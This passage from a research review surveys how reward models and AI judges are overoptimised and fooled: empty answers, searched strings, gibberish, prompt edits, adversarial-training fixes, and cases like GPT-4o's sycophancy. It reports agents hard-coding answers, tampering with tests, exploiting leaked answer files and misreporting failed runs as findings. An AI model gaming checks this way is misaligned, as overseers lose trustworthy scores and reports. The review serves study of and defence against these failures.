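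In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes, then trained smaller judges from the same model family on its labels. Some judges reasoned in writing before choosing a story, and others, like the gold model, answered directly. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on human-written stories. But when the judges were used to train policies, using a form of DPO with fresh samples, the direct judges produced the policy with the higher peak gold score in seven of eight matched settings.

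Policies may exploit reasoning judges more easily, or the direct judges may resemble the gold model in ways unrelated to good writing. Raychev and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations, partly because they had also trained the two kinds of judge by different methods. They asked another large model to compare stories from two of the settings, and it preferred the direct judges' policies in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. This model also came from the same family, so even a clear result would have been weak evidence. In one setting where the direct judge's policy had the higher gold score, 94% of its stories began with the same line.

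The objection weakens some conclusions more than others. A gold score that rises and then falls is good evidence that optimisation outran what the proxy had learned, and there is no obvious reason to expect human preferences to be easier for a proxy to learn than another network's. If the gold score keeps rising, that is much weaker evidence that the answers are improving. Coste and colleagues report that pessimistic ensembles eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling, but their result covers only errors that the gold model didn't share. Using a gold model from a different family, as Aouad and colleagues did, probably helps with errors that come from pretraining, but not with mistakes in the gold model's own labels.

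Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas might not hold for policies capable of deliberately manipulating a judge, which their own policies were not. The later experiments don't test that warning because their policies are still fairly small, with those of Raychev and colleagues having at most 8 billion parameters. Collecting human ratings at a few points along each curve would be an inexpensive way to check whether the gold model's score diverges from people's judgement before that score peaks.

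## Searching for inputs that fool released reward models and judges

Gao and colleagues, and most of those who followed them, trained reward models for their own experiments. Other researchers test reward models and judges that developers have released for general use, by looking for inputs that score much higher than they deserve. These tests range in severity from rewording existing answers without querying the judge to training a language model solely to raise the judge's score.

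### Rewordings and empty answers

RewardBench is a standard test for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and the model passes if it scores the better answer higher. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered these items in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged, such as paraphrasing the answers, adding typos or putting quotation marks around the text. They chose the alterations without looking at any particular model, rather than searching for ones that fooled it. All ten leading reward models they tested still lost accuracy. Some did worse than chance on the more misleading alterations, one of which added the comment "bad" to each line of correct code and "good" to each line of faulty code.

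A reward model can do well on RewardBench's original maths problems for the wrong reason. Correct answers always put the result in a box, and wrong answers always put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could cut accuracy from more than 95% to 73%.

Judges may even give credit to answers with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run went wrong. A large language model compared a policy's answers with reference answers and replied yes or no. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only openings such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", but the judge kept marking them correct.

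Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten empty answers, including a colon and a single blank space, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The table shows the share of empty answers that some of these judges accepted, and how well those judges agreed with people on ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

| Judge | Accepted on average | Worst phrase and question set | Agreement with people |
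|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

The last row shows their repaired judge. They took the first sentence from each of 20,000 model-written solutions and labelled it as a wrong answer, since it typically only restates the task. They then added these sentences to 160,000 ordinary training examples. None of the ten test phrases was in the new data, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. The other judges in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

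*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) replaced the hand-picked phrases with an automated search. The search had access to the judge's next-word probabilities and the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no". It considered only short strings to which the judge assigned fairly high probability, since a policy might plausibly write those during training. For 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set, at least one of the strings it found turned a correct "no" into a "yes" on more than 90% of questions. The ten known phrases had average success rates of 54% to 72% on three question sets and 97% on the fourth.

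That comparison favours the search, which could have hundreds of strings to try on each question. A typical single string worked about 30% of the time. The strings also replaced the whole answer. When Li and colleagues instead added them to the end of a wrong solution, the success rate was at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges, though it reached 58% for Omni-Judge, a specialised maths judge. No appended string fooled the repaired judge from Zhao and colleagues, but the new strings fooled it on up to 9.6% of questions when used as the whole answer. Li and colleagues found those strings by searching against other models, so a search against the repaired judge might find more effective ones.

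Filtering the input is enough to protect some judges. Filtering out strings with unusual symbols, formatting markers or words like "answer" cut Omni-Judge's error rate on one set of strings from 30.4% to 1.4%. Qwen3-30B's rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary text also fooled it. The string "Okay," alone fooled it on at least half of the questions in every question set.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

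These phrases at least look like the start of an answer. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reward model would also give high scores to text that nobody could mistake for an answer. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model against a released reward model, with access only to its scores. They scrambled everything the language model wrote with a fixed substitution before the reward model scored it, so writing a good answer did not help. They tried two substitutions.

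Their main target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench.

| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.5 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Scrambled text before training | −18.2 | 1.1% |
| Scrambled text after training | +43.8 | 100% |

The winning texts mixed repeated code terms, punctuation and fragments of several languages. The other substitution averaged +33.6. Against a second reward model, built on Qwen, the two attacks averaged +16.9 and +14.8, compared with +8.1 for GPT-5.

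The high scores must come from particular patterns that the search found, not simply from the text being unlike the reward model's training data. Random tokens are just as unlike the ordinary answers the model was trained on, and they scored badly. The high-scoring patterns are also extremely rare. The best and worst of eight random texts differed by only 1.8 points on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 if the scores are roughly normal. The trained gibberish scored more than 70 standard deviations above the random average, so nobody could have predicted its score from a random sample.

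The patterns' scores also depend oddly on length. With the second substitution, the first 1,792 tokens of the gibberish scored about +7, well below GPT-5's average, but the full 2,048 tokens scored above +30. Someone who checked only shorter extracts would have missed the problem.

Ordinary training is unlikely to lead to such text. Zhang and colleagues used no KL penalty, and their substitution prevented the policy from writing normal language. A simple filter would also reject the results. The experiment still shows that the reward model's largest errors are far larger than the differences between real answers, as assumed in the argument about a perfect signal and a flawed copy. A search restricted to readable text has fewer options, but its results are harder to filter out.

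### Scores for reasoning steps

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested three open process reward models for mathematics under increasing adversarial pressure. They first had GPT-4o edit existing solutions. Rephrasing the steps usually changed the score by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, as it should. Inserting a false assumption into the reasoning should have lowered the score a lot. It lowered a Qwen model's score by 0.78 on average, but a Skywork model's by only 0.15.

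They then used the models' weights to choose up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. For a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters, the tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95 on the eight solutions used in the search, and from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight new ones. For a Skywork model with 7 billion parameters, the gain on new solutions was at most 0.07. The search failed against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose scores on new solutions hardly changed.

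Finally, they trained a small policy on problems from a difficult mathematics competition, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence is almost word for word one of the empty phrases in Zhao and colleagues' test.

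The Qwen model's overall score is the lowest of its step scores, which explains the collapse. A solution with several steps can fail at any of them, so the safest response is a sentence that makes no mathematical claim and therefore has no step that can be wrong.

To find out what the Skywork-trained policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 for the untrained policy, so 43% of the gain depended on the wording. The rest of the gain doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, because accuracy barely changed during training. The experiment is good evidence that scores can rise without accuracy improving. It is weak evidence about how much a flawed judge hurts accuracy, because the problems may have been too hard for such a small policy under any reward.

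### Judges of harmful output

Safety researchers use judges to decide whether an attack has made a chatbot produce something harmful. Many attacks generate large numbers of outputs and count as successful if the judge flags just one. Although the attacks target the chatbot, this best-of-n selection also puts optimisation pressure on the judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges with 6,642 human labels. The outputs came from four chatbots and five attack methods, the simplest of which repeated the harmful request many times. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges' average accuracy was between 50% and 60%. Moving the threshold for "harmful" didn't help. For one judge and one chatbot, the probability that a harmful output scored higher than a harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack (0.5 is chance).

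These figures cover only chatbot outputs that another judge had already flagged, because people labelled no others. This removed most of the easy cases, such as plain refusals, and the four judges would surely look better with those included. But flagged outputs are the ones that attack researchers count as successes, and people considered only 1,437 of these 6,642 outputs harmful. One attack, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, looked the most successful in one comparison but the least successful after a correction for false alarms.

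Combining judges didn't solve the problem either. For several kinds of harmful request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the reward models in an ensemble can also share mistakes.

### Training on the failures

The obvious remedy is to add the failures to the judge's training data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) does this in a loop called Adv-RM.

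1. Take the target reward model and a second reward model that is likely to make different mistakes.
2. Use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that the second model scores as low as possible, while the target scores them above an ordinary answer to the same prompt.
3. Keep the answers on which the two models disagree far more than they do on ordinary answers.
4. Pair each one with an ordinary answer and label the ordinary answer as better, with no human check.
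5. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again.

The attack works well on large released models. Four annotators compared 50 pairs of answers for each method without knowing which method had produced them. They judged the reward model's preference wrong in every case for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, in 83% of cases for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, and in 79% for a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Training a policy against the same reward model for too long succeeded only 18–24% of the time. Each model had a different weakness. The Skywork model rewarded answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model accepted gibberish in the middle of long texts, and the largest gave high scores to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model transferred weakly or not at all to the others.

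Bukharin and colleagues tested the repair on smaller, 8-billion-parameter reward models. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Accuracy on RewardBench was almost unchanged, at 84.0% compared with 83.3%. Policies trained against the repaired models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. In the experiments with a gold model, the best quality a policy reached rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a later and gentler decline. The process took three times as much computation as ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike.

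The evaluators in these experiments were all models, including the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model that the same attack had fooled. Another evaluator, a 405-billion-parameter Llama model, recognised only 24% of the attacks on that Nemotron model as failures, whereas people recognised 83%. Evaluators like these could also miss some reward hacking in the later policies.

In *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) propose REFORM, a loop that doesn't need a second reward model. They train one language model on the preference data and another on the same data with the labels reversed, so that the first tends to write good answers and the second bad ones. For the 5% of training pairs that the target reward model ranks most confidently, REFORM has both models write new answers. It uses the reward model to choose among likely next words, favouring low scores for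 the first model and high scores for the second. It then adds the answers that reverse the ranking to the training data, with corrected labels, and retrains the reward model. Unlike Adv-RM, REFORM also finds good answers that score too low.

They tested the repaired models on answers with padding, repetition, misspellings and capitalised words, none of which they had deliberately put in the training data. The repaired models lost less accuracy on average than the originals, though they did slightly worse with capitals. Accuracy on unaltered answers fell a little, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Policies trained with the repaired models wrote answers that were equally readable and that a Gemini model rated slightly less harmful. The later version, *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2026), adds a 14-billion-parameter model and improves robustness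 by 35–45% on average. These results are for four fixed alterations, and a new search for inputs that fool the repaired model would be a much harder test.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, ran searches of this kind and checked which defences carry over to which attacks. During ordinary training, their method makes an altered copy of each answer in a batch and penalises the reward model if the copy scores higher than the original. The copies contain typo-like edits, word swaps chosen with the model's gradients, or unrelated sentences. A separate defence penalises any difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase.

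The attack took worse answers that every model had correctly ranked below the better ones and edited them until they scored higher. Each search could run for up to 512 rounds, with 256 candidates per round. The last column of the table gives the results of a simpler test, which measured how often inserting an unrelated sentence into a good answer raised its score.

| Training | Typo-like edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Unrelated sentence |
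|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% | 95% | 99% | 2.3% |
| Typo-like edits | 67% | 88% | 96% | 1.8% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 74% | 68% | 97% | 2.0% |
| Unrelated sentences | 85% | 92% | 98% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 93% | 94% | 99% | 2.2% |
| Combined | 63% | 65% | 97% | 0.03% |

Each defence works best against the attack it trained on and helps less against the others. None of them stops swaps that put in words a language model considers plausible, although combined training raised the average number of edits needed from 49 to 83. (Some of these swaps may have improved a bad answer, so not every success is necessarily a mistake by the reward model.)

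The paraphrase row seems to contradict Wu and colleagues, who found that the same kind of training roughly halved the accuracy lost to their alterations on difficult chat items, from 16.6 points to 8.7. The training also helped against alterations quite unlike paraphrases. The results probably differ partly because Wu and colleagues fixed their alterations in advance. A reward model that is less sensitive to wording can handle a fixed list well, but a search with more than 100,000 attempts will usually find some wording that still fools it.

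Combined training of reward models modestly improves the policies trained with them. Tamber and colleagues trained policies with ordinary reward models and with ones that had undergone combined training, then had a Gemini model compare the policies' answers. It preferred the policy whose reward model had undergone combined training in about 46% of comparisons and the other policy in 39–43%, with the rest tied. The policies trained with the more robust reward models also stayed closer to their starting point.

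Li and colleagues showed the clearest effect on training. They fine-tuned a judge, Qwen3-30B, on the strings from their search, then used it to train policies on two sets of maths problems. None of the 20 runs with the fine-tuned judge collapsed into answers that fooled it, compared with 8 of 20 with the original judge. If the fine-tuning made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about once in 600 experiments. The policies never saw the strings, so the search had found weaknesses that policies also learn to exploit in ordinary training.

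For Omni-Judge, the choice of training examples mattered more than their number. Training on a random selection of strings stopped almost all attacks from the same pool, but strings found on other families of models still worked 32% of the time. Training on a selection balanced across nine kinds of string cut that rate to 10%, and nearly 4,000 newly discovered strings worked 12% of the time.

### What predicts robustness

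A high benchmark score is poor evidence that a judge will withstand a search for inputs that fool it, because benchmarks test answers written as genuine attempts rather than inputs that only a search would produce. The Skywork model that preferred gibberish to GPT-5's answers led its benchmark. In Wu and colleagues' test, the most accurate of seven conventional reward models lost first place after 18 of the 28 alterations. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people about as well as the repaired judge did on ordinary answers, but it accepted two-thirds of the empty answers.

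Larger models aren't consistently harder to fool either. Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5. The smallest accepted the fewest empty answers, but its judgements matched people's barely more often than chance. Errors rose at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The larger Skywork process model resisted a search that fooled the smaller one, but this comparison covers only one pair of models.

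When Zhao and colleagues asked judges to write out their reasoning before answering and took a majority vote of five attempts, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty answers fell from 67% to 51%, but the 7-billion-parameter version's rose from 13% to 40%. Leaving the question out of the prompt, so that the judge saw only the answer and the reference, often helped more. On one set of school arithmetic problems, it cut the larger model's rate from 88% to zero. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%, and a judge often needs to see those questions anyway.

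Even results for a single judge can vary between studies. Zhao and colleagues found that Omni-Judge accepted 14% of empty answers on average and 54% in the worst case. Li and colleagues tried the same ten phrases on it and found a rate of almost zero. The most likely cause is a difference in the text surrounding the answer. If so, whether a judge appears robust can depend on the wording of the prompt, and developers should test a judge exactly as they will use it.

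### What a failed search proves

If 3,000 randomly chosen inputs all pass, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 inputs of that kind would fail. A search that finds no failures supports a weaker conclusion, because its inputs aren't a random sample. It shows only that one method found nothing with one budget and one set of allowed changes.

In the best example, a search with access to the Qwen process reward model's weights failed to fool it, but a policy with access only to its scores then reached a perfect score within 100 updates. The search could only add tokens to a flawed solution, so the flawed steps kept the minimum step score low, while the policy could leave the solution out.

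The results of a search also depend on where it starts. Li and colleagues searched among strings to which Omni-Judge itself assigned high probability and got 526 candidates. All but 35 of these contained the correct answer, and each of the 35 worked on only one question. Strings found on other models, however, fooled Omni-Judge on more than 96% of questions in three of the four sets. Similarly, the repaired reward model may still have had serious weaknesses when Adv-RM failed after two rounds, because Adv-RM looks for answers on which two reward models disagree and so misses any bad answer that both overrate.

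Tamber and colleagues also found that reward models look more robust than they are when the search budget is small, so they recorded how many edits each attack needed as well as whether it succeeded. Combined training raised the average number of edits needed to fool a reward model with gradient-guided swaps from 94 to 272. This count is more useful to a developer than a pass-or-fail result, because a training run also has a limited budget and may end before the policy finds a flaw. The protection shrinks if the developer trains for longer or uses a policy that searches more efficiently.

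## Judges failing in real training and agent work

Developers find some failures during ordinary development work, when nobody is attacking the judge. Many of the best-known cases involve hand-written checks, such as software tests and scoring scripts. These cases show that models find and use exploits, but a flaw in a script is little evidence about whether a learned judge would fail in the same place.

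### Users' approval as a reward

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished, because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the clicks probably added to the increase in sycophancy. The account doesn't explain how clicks became a reward. Presumably a model predicted how users would react, since training needs scores for answers no user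 has seen.

A change in weighting can reverse the direction of training. In a made-up example, a more flattering version of an answer loses 1 point on the primary signal and gains 3 on predicted approval. If approval has 10% of the weight, flattery changes the total by −0.9 + 0.3 = −0.6, and training discourages it. At 30%, the change is −0.7 + 0.9 = +0.2, and training encourages it.

This looks mostly like a case of bad labels. The clicks may have accurately recorded what users liked in the moment, and a reward model that predicted them perfectly would still have favoured flattery. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The case is therefore good evidence that an outer alignment failure can reach a widely used product, but weak evidence about how reward models score unfamiliar answers.

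The checks before release had some of the same bias as the reward. None of the standard evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also ran a trial with a small share of users, measuring thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among other things, and the results were good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched. It has since promised to let such concerns block a release. The company's explanation of the sycophancy is an early assessment that doesn't compare training runs with one change left out at a time, so it isn't clear how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks.

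### A judge inside a self-improving agent

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems that improve their own prompts, mostly for reviewing contracts. One language model rewrites another's instructions. The system then scores the results, often with a judge, and keeps changes that don't lower the score. No weights change, but the repeated selection still puts optimization pressure on the judge.

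In one case, a judge compared the agent's explanation of each problem with a human reviewer's. The judge gave too much credit for certain stock terms. Without being directed to those terms, the optimiser began adding boilerplate full of them to every explanation. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at identifying defects.

Wahi also tuned a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. Its ratings exactly matched 80% of the labels on the 15 repositories used for tuning, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54. If the full set includes those 15, the judge matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. However, senior engineers scored only the 15, and a model calibrated to come within 0.3 points of their scores on average labelled the rest. The drop may therefore reflect errors in the model's labels as well as overfitting to a small sample.

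Four rounds of rewriting the judge's instructions didn't improve its agreement with the labels. Making it write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, which Wahi considers the only reliable gain. But the first version agreed with the labels on 25 repositories and the last on 28, and each was run only once, so the improvement over the first version could be chance.

The judge gave 4 out of 5 to a library that contained production passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive. It had noticed the relevant code but misjudged its quality, so telling it to read more carefully probably wouldn't have helped.

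Another judge reviewed proposed changes to the prompts before the system applied them. Over about 50 rounds, this judge approved six changes that the system later reversed because they made measured performance worse. One of them cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

Other failures in the same systems had nothing to do with a judge's opinions:

- Agents found a file of cached answers and scored 100% on a set of contracts where they scored 68.1% without access to it.
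- The optimiser replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning usable scores, and a script filled in 3 for each one. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell and the broken prompt won.
- A data bug marked some non-compliant contracts as compliant, and the optimiser deleted correct tax rules to agree with the bad labels.

Wahi now lets mechanical checks overrule the judge and also includes test cases that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. These are sensible defences against leaked answers and broken scripts. They help less with the judge's own errors, because no mechanical rule can determine whether an explanation is good.

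### Models judging their own work

Agents also act as judges when they choose between drafts or decide that a task is finished. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. An agent that decides on its own when such work is finished may therefore stop too early.

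*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example of poor self-assessment from an earlier round of the same project. GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

Models may also favour their own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this self-preference and sometimes increased it.

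Models also judge poorly when self-preference can't be the cause. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, both written by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, with a sampling error of about 5 points. The comparable figures are an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. The pairs should have been relatively easy, because the benchmark kept only judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence.

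Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists on research ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. But a fairly small reward model trained on the ratings did up to 27% better than leading models and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. The judges' weak agreement therefore seems to come partly from a lack of relevant training data. These results don't show whether the reward model would remain accurate if a policy were trained to maximize its scores.

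These studies measure a judge's errors when no model is being optimised against it, and not all of these errors would distort training. If every candidate answer comes from the same model, a constant preference for that model's work raises all the scores equally and does not affect training. The preference does harm when a system chooses between its own draft and a person's, or decides that its work needs no human revision.

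### Cheating on hand-written tests

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto et al., 2026) gave seven agents prediction problems with a shortcut planted in the data. In one problem, records from the same source, such as one user or device, appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could raise its public score by looking up each source's average instead of learning to predict, but this didn't work on hidden data from new sources.

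The agents exploited such shortcuts in 57.1% of runs, with rates for individual agents from 20.8% to 76.1%. The lowest rate is misleading because that agent often logged no experiments. In the runs where it logged some, its rate was 46.8%. Following an instruction to raise the public score doesn't fully explain the shortcuts, because half the runs included an explicit rule against them and the rate in those was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the rule.

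Two AI judges decided which runs counted as hacking. They agreed 93.6% of the time, and Prasad and colleagues checked them against human annotations. A third judge, from a model family that none of the agents belonged to, gave a similar overall hacking rate of 59.5%. The first two judges showed no significant leniency towards agents from their own families. Runs labelled as hacking also did much worse on hidden data than on the public test, but the judges were shown the hidden scores, so this gap doesn't independently confirm the labels.

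*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) found far less cheating on programming problems, even though agents could read and edit the tests. On 145 clearly specified problems, three commercial coding agents each wrote expected answers into their code or tampered with the tests between one and three times. On nine problems whose tests rejected some valid solutions, the agents cheated two, three and four times. Cheating rates depend heavily on how hard the problems are to solve honestly, so neither benchmark provides a general rate of reward hacking.

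Gabor and colleagues used hidden tests, AI judges and a check for edited files to detect hacks, and people reviewed whatever these flagged. The AI judges worked better than the hidden tests, which some solutions passed using rules of thumb that didn't solve the general problem. Reviewers only spot-checked the unflagged solutions, so the reported hacking rates are lower bounds.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) summarises a November 2025 Anthropic study, which found that models that learned to reward hack in production training environments could develop wider misbehaviour, including pretending to be aligned, cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage. If exploiting a learned judge has the same effect, a judge's errors could cause harm well beyond the answers it overrates.

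### How many hacks detectors miss

Quan and colleagues combined 11 public datasets related to reward hacking and tested six general language models as detectors on 5,021 examples. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.962, meaning it gave a randomly chosen hack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean example about 96% of the time. It had a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, compared with 35.3% for the weakest detector.

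When hacks are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hacks and flags 3.5% of clean outputs. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are hacks, it flags 90 of them along with about 350 clean outputs, so only about a fifth of its alarms are real.

Detectors did worse on long agent transcripts. The four strongest models tested on all the data were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of multi-step tool use than on the others, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. These two datasets also differ in the kinds of hacking they contain and in how people or models labeled them, so transcript length and format may not be the whole cause.

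The benchmark can include only hacks that somebody has already recognised. Two detectors can help estimate how many remain if their misses are independent. Suppose one finds 60 hacks, another finds 50, and 45 are on both lists. The second has found 75% of the first one's hacks. If its 50 are also 75% of the total, there are about 67 hacks, of which the detectors have missed about two. But if both also miss another 100 hacks, the lists and the estimate stay the same. AI judges probably share some blind spots, as the reward models in ensembles do, so agreement between them can't establish how many failures go undetected.

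### Exploits written in plain language

Another approach is to make what the optimiser learns easier to read. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) compared reinforcement learning with prompt optimisation, which repeatedly rewrites a model's standing instructions to raise its reward without changing its weights. They tested both in three settings with flawed rewards. In one, a language model graded chains of words, and the user asked the policy to list possible faults in its own chain. An honest list could lead the grader to mark links as invalid, so the policy could score better by leaving out the criticism.

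One study used an AI judge to check whether responses that exploited the reward followed a strategy stated in the optimised prompt or in the reasoning of the model trained with reinforcement learning. The judges agreed with human annotators on 88% of labels, while the annotators agreed with each other on 93%. Among policies that hacked often, the optimised prompts stated the strategy more consistently than the reasoning did. Deleting the instructions that stated it reduced hacking and raised true reward, although the model that deleted them had been told which hack to remove.

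Biddulph and Carroll chose hacks simple enough to carry out without written reasoning, which favours prompts in the comparison. They also told the optimiser to look for hacks in most runs, though prompts seemed easier to monitor even without this instruction. A few prompts caused hacking without describing it.

A judge can read an instruction without knowing what it will do. Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a small edit can have effects that are hard to predict. The six approved changes that Wahi's system had to reverse fit this argument, since the judge had read all of them.

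Prompt optimisation may also miss exploits that reinforcement learning would find. In two of the three settings, no prompt fully matched the reward that reinforcement learning reached, though reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model being optimised. An optimised prompt or a training run without hacks is therefore only weak evidence that the reward is sound, since stronger optimisation might still find a flaw.

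## Can people find the failures?

To fix a flaw in a judge, people need to find an input that exposes the flaw and recognise that the judge scored it wrongly. Either step can be hard while the other is easy. The gibberish that outscored GPT-5 is obviously not a good answer, but finding it took a reinforcement learning run. A coding assistant that has learned to write fake bug fixes produces plenty of them without anyone searching, but a busy reviewer may approve them all.

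More labelling helps only when people can recognise the failure. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with enough comparisons, the gap between two answers' scores settles at log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of annotators who prefer the first answer. If 90% prefer a real fix to a fake one, the real fix ends up 2.2 points ahead. If the fake looks so good that only 40% prefer the real one, the fake ends up 0.4 points ahead, and further comparisons only reinforce the wrong ranking. Once developers have seen gibberish, they can relabel it and retrain the judge, but an error that also fools the labeller enters the training data as a success.

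### Helping people to search

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) studied how to find failures in a task where they are mostly easy to recognise. The team, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had a language model continue fan-fiction stories by one sentence and trained a classifier to reject any continuation that introduced a new injury to a character. They wanted the classifier to let no new injuries through, as a small-scale model of an AI system that must never take a catastrophic action.

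The team attacked the classifier in three ways and retrained it on the results each time:

- Contractors wrote their own stories with injuries while watching how the classifier's score changed.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' successful examples, and people checked whether the paraphrases still described an injury.
- Contractors rewrote existing violent passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, with those that lowered the score most at the top.

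Paraphrasing produced 12,514 training examples, compared with 1,492 from unaided writing and 4,904 from the tool. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler explained to Filan that paraphrasing was productive because people can check an example much faster than they can write one. In one story that fooled the original classifier, a character insists he is fine, another tells him to look at his hand, and the final sentence reveals that he has only one hand. An attentive reader sees the injury at once, but the text never mentions a wound.

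The table gives the average time a contractor needed to find a failure.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training doubled the time, but better tools won back most of that. A contractor with the tool needed only six minutes more against the retrained classifier than an unaided contractor had needed against the original. (The 44-minute figure is also rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 31 to 67 minutes.)

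Even the slowest of these searches was far more efficient than reading random outputs. Every version of the classifier missed only two or three of the 2,447 injuries in about 100,000 ordinary continuations, so finding one miss at random would take tens of thousands of labels. The team estimated that this would cost about $10,000, compared with about $8 for a contractor using the tool against the original classifier.

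Adversarial training did not measurably change the miss rate on ordinary text. That rate was low because the team set the classifier to reject any continuation it scored as more than about 0.2% likely to contain an injury. This threshold also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations, but human raters hardly noticed any loss of quality. Stories have many acceptable next sentences, so rejecting some does little harm. On a task with only a few good answers, an equally strict threshold would probably reduce quality more.

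Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing", and the team later decided that its first announcement had been too positive. Contractors had relied on a handful of strategies. They were also told to push the score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline injuries, which left few blatant ones in the training data. A researcher on the team then spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a story in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The retrained classifier gave the story a 0.10% probability of containing an injury.

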